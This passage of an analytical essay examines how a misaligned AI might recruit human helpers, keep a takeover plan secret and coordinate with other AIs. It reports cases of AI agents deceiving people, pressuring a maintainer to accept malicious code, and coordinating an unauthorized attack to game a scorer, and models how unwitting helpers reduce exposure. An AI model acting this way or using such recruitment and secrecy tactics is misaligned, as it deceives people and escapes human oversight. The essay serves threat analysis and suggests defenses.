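Even if a leader refused to ally with a misaligned AI, members of the leader's staff could still help it. An engineer, a bank clerk or a soldier has much less to offer than a state, but an AI could approach many of them and might need help from only a few.

### What an AI would need people for

The human allies in Karnofsky's scenarios would give an AI legal standing, since under current law it can't own a building or sign a lease. An AI would also need people for physical work, because they still repair power lines and run chip factories. Some tasks require access, such as a key to a server room or the authority to approve a payment. An AI trying to govern would also need legitimacy, because many soldiers would ignore an order from a computer program that they would obey from a minister they recognize.

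All these needs may shrink. Robots could take over the physical work. Companies that let AI agents approve payments or change code give them access that once required an employee. A legislature could let AIs own property. Legitimacy may be the hardest to replace because it depends on what people accept, but an AI with enough robots to enforce its orders could do without it. An AI that acted early would therefore need more helpers than one that waited.

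### What studies of spies suggest

There are no known cases of people knowingly helping an AI seize power, so the closest evidence comes from people who betrayed their own governments. A popular list of their motives is MICE, which stands for money, ideology, compromise or coercion, and ego. Charney (2014), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, traces the list to Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979.

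Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947*, a study for the US Defense Department, examined 209 Americans who had committed espionage-related offenses. The table shows their only or main motive, by when they began:

| Main motive | 1947–1979 (68 people) | 1980–1989 (74) | 1990–2015 (67) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Divided loyalties | 22% | 18% | 35% |
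| Disgruntlement | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| Ingratiation | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| Coercion | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Thrills or recognition | 1% | 3% | 1% |

Divided loyalties means putting another country or cause ahead of the United States, and ingratiation means wanting to please someone. Since 1990, divided loyalties have been almost as common a main motive as money, and coercion has disappeared. That suggests threats are a poor way to recruit insiders, although an AI might be able to make more serious threats than a human blackmailer.

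Of the spies who began after 1990, 60% volunteered and 68% received no payment. Many of the unpaid spies may still have wanted money. Across the whole period, about half of the unpaid spies got caught before they had passed anything on, and about a quarter acted from ideology or loyalty and didn't ask to be paid. These percentages are rough because Herbig could study only offenders the authorities had found, and she judged their motives from public sources.

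Betrayal is also very rare. According to Taylor and Snow (2010), fewer than one in 100,000 people with access to classified information ever commit treason. A human recruiter could spend a career looking for one such person, but a popular chatbot talks with millions of people every week, and some of them might volunteer.

### Money

The idea of an AI hiring a person became famous in March 2023, when OpenAI described a safety test of GPT-4. The model gave a TaskRabbit worker a false reason for needing help and persuaded the worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. A researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and acted on the model's behalf, so the test was better evidence that GPT-4 could lie convincingly than that it could hire someone on its own.

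AI agents can now hire people more directly through RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026 that lets them search for people, assign them tasks and pay them. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* said the site was probably a gimmick and described an offer of $100 to hold up a sign in public. But the jobs also included attending meetings and signing or submitting documents, according to Qazinform's *AI now hires humans for physical world tasks* (2026). Such workers could give an AI some of the access and legal standing it lacks.

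By December 2026 RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* claimed more than 787,000 profiles, but far fewer jobs were available. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) found 779 tasks on RentAHuman and a smaller rival on May 31, more than half of them already cancelled by whoever had posted them. About 49% of the tasks required someone to act in the physical world. The sites labeled 676 tasks as coming from humans and 72, posted under 20 names, as coming from agents or bots, but nobody had verified the labels. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports that RentAHuman's founder also says people post most of the jobs.

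The market in which AIs employ people is still small, but some workers will evidently take a job without knowing what it is for. Pérez Colomé describes a listing that offered €9 for walking slowly in circles outside Porto's city hall for ten minutes and filming it. The listing gave no reason, and someone did it. The errand was harmless, so it is only weak evidence that people would help with a crime. The same person might have refused to carry a package into a power station, or asked for much more than €9.

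### Power and promises

An AI could also offer to help an ambitious officer or executive get ahead of rivals, and could deliver some of that help in advance. A person who rose this way might be unable to keep the position without the AI's continued help, much as Mir Jafar depended on the East India Company's troops.

The AI could deliver its largest rewards only after taking over, so helpers would have to trust it to keep its promises. Suppose a takeover would leave the helpers it rewarded 1,000 points better off and everyone else 1,000 points worse off, and that the risk of prison makes helping 10 points worse. Someone whose help would raise the chance of a takeover from 5% to 10% should refuse unless they are more than 30% sure that the AI will keep its word. Someone who thinks the chance is 10% whatever they do needs to be only a little over 5% sure. Promises should therefore work better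 on minor helpers than on the few people whose help would be decisive.

Human helpers would again face the commitment problem, in a worse form than spies do. An intelligence agency has a reason to look after a defector because it wants others to defect later, but an AI that had won would need no more recruits. It could pay in stages, but payments made while it needed help would be little evidence of what it would do afterward. Some AIs might keep promises because their training had made them value honesty, but a helper would have to know that this training had worked in an AI whose other goals had gone wrong.

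Small jobs avoid most of this difficulty. On RentAHuman, a third party holds the payment in escrow until the work is done, so a worker doesn't need to trust the AI or expect it to win.

### Affection

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced its chatbot model GPT-4o with GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI brought the old model back as an option within days. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analyzed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed a personal attachment to GPT-4o, for example as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they can't show how most users felt.

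The protest continued, and *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. The users had won six more months of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, but OpenAI retired it on February 13, 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional rapport can lead its users to oppose its retirement. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) suggests that users' attachment may lead companies to keep such models running longer than is technically best.

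Lai and Wu studied what users posted, so they couldn't test whether anything GPT-4o wrote had encouraged the campaign. The campaign may not have needed such encouragement, because people defend things they like, and many of these users were customers who had lost a product they were paying for. They broke no laws, and they might have behaved differently if they had thought the model was dangerous. But a warning from its maker might not have persuaded them. In November 2025 an OpenAI employee publicly called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned", according to Wu, and the campaign continued.

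### Conviction

A helper who believes in the AI's cause may not need payment or friendship. AI systems have become good at changing minds, at least for a while. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. AI moved their ratings 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

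The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could deliver. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to similar limits, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation also predicted the conversation's effect better than the number of accurate claims did.

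The fourth experiment tested whether people would act. Each of 2,888 participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, a conversation with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average gift by 21.3 pence. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by 6.6 pence.

Most of the change in attitudes didn't last. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted people from the first three experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. People who had talked to the AI about the charity were no more generous than others in a new donation decision about four and a half months later. Betraying an employer is also a much bigger step than giving a few pence to a respected charity. However, these participants mostly had short conversations with an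 unfamiliar AI, whereas an AI recruiter could talk to the same person every day.

Some people already think rule by AI would be good. In a 2021 survey by IE University in Spain, 51% of Europeans supported giving some seats in their national parliament to an AI. One could argue for going further because human rulers fight wars, take bribes, favor their own supporters and neglect people who can't vote, such as future generations. An AI would have no family to enrich and could consider far more information. If it would govern better, keeping humans in charge would lead to more deaths.

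Others care less about how AI would treat people than about what AI might become. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants, and the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for succession to AI rather than resist it. On this view, minds wiser or happier than ours would be worthy heirs, and it is a prejudice to prefer humans merely because they are human.

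People can hold these views sincerely without wanting a violent takeover. Most of the arguments depend on the AI having good values, so their supporters would have reason to oppose a misaligned AI if they recognized it. But an AI with bad values could make the same arguments, and its supporters might have no way to remove it once they found out. A smaller group might welcome an AI successor even if most people rejected its goals. Evidence of misalignment wouldn't change their minds, and they would resemble the spies who acted out of loyalty to another cause and asked for nothing in return.

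### How long could a plan stay secret?

An AI has to approach people before they can help it, and they may refuse. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes one such refusal during an AISI hacking test in July 2026. An agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press one of the project's volunteer maintainers to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

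AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models and found 19 unauthorized actions across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The testers had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible by permitted means. AISI couldn't tell whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people. The agent was trying to finish a task people had set rather than gain power, but an AI with larger aims could put the same kind of pressure on someone.

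Recruitment is dangerous for the AI because people who refuse may report it. Suppose one person in ten agrees to help. To recruit ten helpers, the AI has to approach about 100 people, and 90 refuse. If each of those 90 has only a 5% chance of reporting the approach, the chance that at least one does is 99%, even if none of the helpers talks.

Helpers are a risk too. If each of *n* helpers independently has a probability *p* of exposing the plan, the chance that someone does is

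1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Helpers | *p* = 5% | *p* = 1% | *p* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

The risk of exposure grows with time. If each helper has a 5% chance of exposing the plan each year, there is a 79% chance that at least one of ten helpers will expose it within three years.

Nobody knows the value of *p* for an AI's helpers. In 2016 the physicist David Robert Grimes used three exposed secrets, including the mass surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed, to estimate that each person involved had about a four-in-a-million chance per year of giving the secret away. But he counted whole organizations, including about 30,000 US National Security Agency staff, and most of them probably had nothing to reveal.

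Helpers who don't know whom they serve are much safer for an AI to use, because they are less likely to expose its plan. If 100 helpers all understood the plan and each had a 5% chance of exposing it, the total risk of exposure would be about 99%. If only five understood it and the other 95 did ordinary-looking jobs, each with a 0.1% chance of exposing it, the total risk would be about 30%. More than 100,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project at its peak, and most didn't know they were helping to build an atomic bomb. The Soviet Union learned about the project from people who did know, such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs.

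Some helpers know they are doing wrong but are mistaken about who benefits. Herbig describes Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst who gave secrets to a businessman called Tai Shen Kuo. Kuo paid for his gambling trips and offered him a future partnership. Bergersen said he would go to jail if anyone found out, but he thought the information was going to Taiwan when it was going to China. He hadn't confessed or told a friend, but the FBI found Kuo's name in another suspect's address book, and Bergersen went to jail.

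An AI can't ask unwitting helpers to take a large risk for its cause, and they may stop as soon as they learn the truth. Someone with a key to a weapons store, for example, is likely to wonder why a stranger wants it. But as machines took over more of the work, an AI might need fewer helpers who understand the plan. If each of these helpers had a 5% chance of exposing it, cutting their number from 100 to five would lower the overall chance of exposure from 99% to 23%.

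Exposure also helps only if someone acts on it, and many governments were slow to act on the first warnings of COVID-19. An open campaign to protect an AI would have no secret to expose, and its members could legally lobby on the AI's behalf.

Governments and companies could make it harder for an AI to recruit helpers in secret. A worker may see only one odd job, but a hiring site or payment company sees thousands of jobs and may notice that the odd ones are connected. Governments could also pay people to report an AI's offers, and promise not to punish helpers who come forward early. If that raised each helper's chance of exposing the plan from 5% to 10%, the chance that at least one of ten helpers would expose it would rise from 40% to 65%.

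## Would AIs be more united than humans?

An AI that recruited human helpers would also depend on other AIs, even if they were only copies of itself. People who worry about human division assume that those AIs would work together better than humans do.

### Copies of one model

A developer can run many copies of a model at once. The copies have the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds, and they can exchange text far faster than people can talk. If training had given the model the goal of building as many factories as possible, every copy would have that goal, and a factory built by any copy would advance it equally.

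But AIs with identical weights don't necessarily share a goal. If two copies each want to maximize the balance of their own bank account, their aims conflict. Philosophers call such goals indexical, because what they refer to depends on who holds them. Most people have some goals of this kind, and an AI that worked for one customer might have them too.

Copies with conflicting goals might still cooperate because they think alike. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each side gets 3 if both are careful and 1 if both go fast. If only one goes fast, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Suppose an AI plays against its own copy and expects it to make the same choice with probability *m*. Being careful then gives the AI 3*m* on average, and going fast gives it *m* + 4(1 − *m*), or 4 − 3*m*. Being careful is better if *m* is above two-thirds.

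Some people don't accept this reasoning because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. The reasoning also requires the copies to be in similar situations. After a month of working for different companies, two copies would have read different documents and might no longer make the same choices.

### Would rival models turn out alike?

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that advanced AIs would probably resemble each other even if several organizations built them. Training a leading model costs far more than running it, so most organizations would use copies of an existing one. Those that trained their own would use a method that had already worked, because a failed training run is expensive. Developers would also use each model to help build the next, and its faults could carry over. Hubinger concluded that advanced AIs would probably be either all aligned with people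 or all misaligned. If they were all misaligned, they could wait and turn on people together, so there might be no smaller betrayal beforehand to warn people.

Critics agreed that developers would probably use similar algorithms but expected them to train models on different data for different jobs. They also pointed out that humans are built alike and still fail to cooperate. Hubinger replied that training favors simple goals, so similar methods could go wrong in similar ways.

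He was partly right about the market, since most organizations use models from a handful of companies. But those models can behave very differently. When Pham and colleagues had several models play the AI race game, a Google model chose the unsafe option almost five times as often as an OpenAI model. This is only weak evidence about the goals these models would have if they were far more capable.

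If AI models are alike, a first failure is less likely, as it is when developers share the same flaws. But if one model is misaligned, there may be no trustworthy AI to oppose it.

### Promises that others can check

AIs may be able to make more reliable promises than people because they are software. One AI might inspect another's code, or two might build a joint successor that pursued a mixture of their goals, as the American and Chinese AIs do in *AI 2027*. But inspection would require an AI to understand another's weights, which human researchers can't yet do reliably, and to get access to them, which a rival company would have strong reason to refuse. Two AIs building a successor would each have to make sure that the other hadn't tampered with it.

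AIs have commitment problems too. Companies replace their models often, so a model's promise is worth little if its successor has different goals. An AI that is improving faster than another may be unable to credibly promise not to exploit its future strength. AIs could also misjudge each other's strength, as Goldstein expects humans and AIs to do.

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit adds that whatever helps AIs trust each other should also help people supervise them. He was responding to *AI could defeat all of us combined*, the Cold Takes essay in which Karnofsky imagined hundreds of millions of AI workers. If AIs can read each other's intentions, their owners may be able to use the same methods. If AIs plot by email, an overseer can read the messages or pose as an AI that wants to join.

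Suppose an AI gains 10 by joining a genuine plot but loses 90 if the invitation is a trap. It should join only if it is more than 90% sure the invitation is genuine. If one invitation in five is a trap set by overseers, and the AI can't tell which, it should refuse them all.

Kulveit expects companies to use AIs to watch other AIs quite effectively. Karnofsky replied that this assumes AI control methods will work, which experts dispute. Kulveit doesn't think company control would be enough to make people safe. AIs that obeyed their owners could still serve companies and states whose interests conflicted with everyone else's.

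### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a hacking test and meant to keep them isolated from each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that many agents had received tasks that were impossible by the permitted method, and that some found they could leave messages for each other in a shared system. Over about five days, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to get a passing result from an automatic scorer. About 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

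Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages. They divided the work among teams, and one agent gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents that were about to stop running passed on their notes, and others risked failing their own tasks to run tests for the group. Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part.

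The agents' similarity may have helped them work together. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal OpenAI model. They often understood messages that gave almost no context, and two of them seem to have independently invented the same kind of mailbox about five hours apart.

However, this cooperation didn't require the agents to share any lasting goal. They had similar tasks and faced the same obstacle, and one agent's success took nothing away from another's. An AI classifier examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when recruitment peaked, and found an interest in the scorer in 97 and a wish to help peers or the group in 21. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have treated each other's messages as instructions.

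The agents also did not unite out of hostility to people. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the report that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The remaining 5% or so were copies of another OpenAI model, so the attack is little evidence of how AIs from rival companies would treat each other.

The agents had some of the same problems as human groups. Some ignored requests to wait, and one gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky step. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing important messages cryptographically, but at least one acted on a signature without checking it. One agent tried to postpone a test that would probably have ruined its own task, and another pressed it to keep its word. One agent refused to join the attack because it judged the attack malicious.

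The agents also shared a mistake. They had worked out the answers within hours, but thought the scorer would check how they had obtained them, so they spent days trying to get around a check that OpenAI hadn't set up.

This case gives mixed support to Kulveit's hope for supervision. The agents' messages were readable, and one agent noted that anybody could post under any name, so a human overseer could have infiltrated the group. But OpenAI didn't collect the messages until July 20, a week after Hugging Face had cut the agents off. Wijk and colleagues had so much to read that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 5% of the attackers had been instances of that same model. They noticed no lies in its analysis but couldn't rule them out, and they warn that it may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

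### Experiments with smaller groups

Copies of one model don't always cooperate. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Giorgio Piatti and colleagues had groups of copies share a resource, such as a stock of fish that recovered if they left enough. Even the best model preserved the resource in fewer than 54% of runs. Also in 2024, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had copies play a game in which each could give up some of what it had so that another gained more than it gave up. Groups of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better over several generations than groups of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

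In 2025 Olivia Long and Carter Teplica had AI models play a game in which they could pay into a common fund. Telling a model that the other players were copies of itself changed how much it cooperated, but didn't always make it cooperate more.

Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros tested mixed groups the same year, in tournaments of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's kept cooperating even when this badly hurt their scores. Companies have since released much more capable models, which may behave differently, and these games were far simpler than the situation in July 2026. Still, the results are evidence against assuming that AIs will side with each other just because they are AIs.

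### Barnett's mixed coalitions

Matthew Barnett, who considers a negotiated settlement likely, doubts that future conflicts would set all AIs against all humans. He expects many groups of people and AIs to compete, without a clear division between aligned and misaligned sides. He notes that a single party rarely holds more than 80% of the wealth among individuals, the revenue among companies or the power among nations. He therefore thinks one AI, or one alliance of AIs, is unlikely to hold enough power to take over easily.

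Barnett also expects AIs to gradually get better at coordinating, which would give people time to notice and respond. He would consider giving AIs legal rights to keep them from uniting over a common grievance. He tentatively put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover in the next 50 years at 10%.

One critic replied that a misaligned AI might have to act quickly, because it might expect to lose any advantage over people once they learned to control AI better or replaced it with a newer model. Other misaligned AIs would have the same reason to hurry. Barnett conceded that this was a real problem but rejected the assumption that misaligned AIs would form a single group.

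Another critic argued that AIs could take control without uniting, just as Spain conquered much of the Americas while competing with England. Barnett answered that the colonizers and the people they conquered had separate legal systems, whereas AIs would inherit human institutions, so people would probably keep substantial rights and property.

This reply depends on who enforces the law. A critic imagined AIs that owned more than 95% of the world's capital but had no say in politics. Human governments would be tempted to tax or seize that wealth, and the AIs would have a strong reason to stop them. Giving AIs political power in proportion to their wealth could prevent that conflict, but people's rights would then depend on the AIs.

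### Partners or junior partners?

A coalition of humans and AIs protects people only as long as its AI members need them or care about them. Suppose two rival AIs each have 45% of the world's power, humans have the other 10%, and any coalition with more than half can win. Either AI could win with human help, so both have a reason to offer humans good terms. If one AI grows to 51%, it can win alone and doesn't need to offer people anything.

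In this example, humans can tip the balance only while their share is larger than the gap between the two AIs. If they had just 1%, they could do so only if the AIs were almost exactly equal. The AIs could also leave humans out by making a deal with each other. If half the humans backed each AI, their efforts would largely cancel out.

In the first half of the eighteenth century, the Iroquois Confederacy in North America protected its independence partly by playing two stronger powers, Britain and France, off against each other. It lost much of that leverage when France lost Canada in 1763. The American Revolution then split the confederacy, with most of its nations fighting for Britain and most of the Oneida siding with the Americans. Britain made peace in 1783 without securing its allies' land. After the war, the Americans no longer needed the Oneida as soldiers, and within a few years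 the state of New York had acquired most of their land too.
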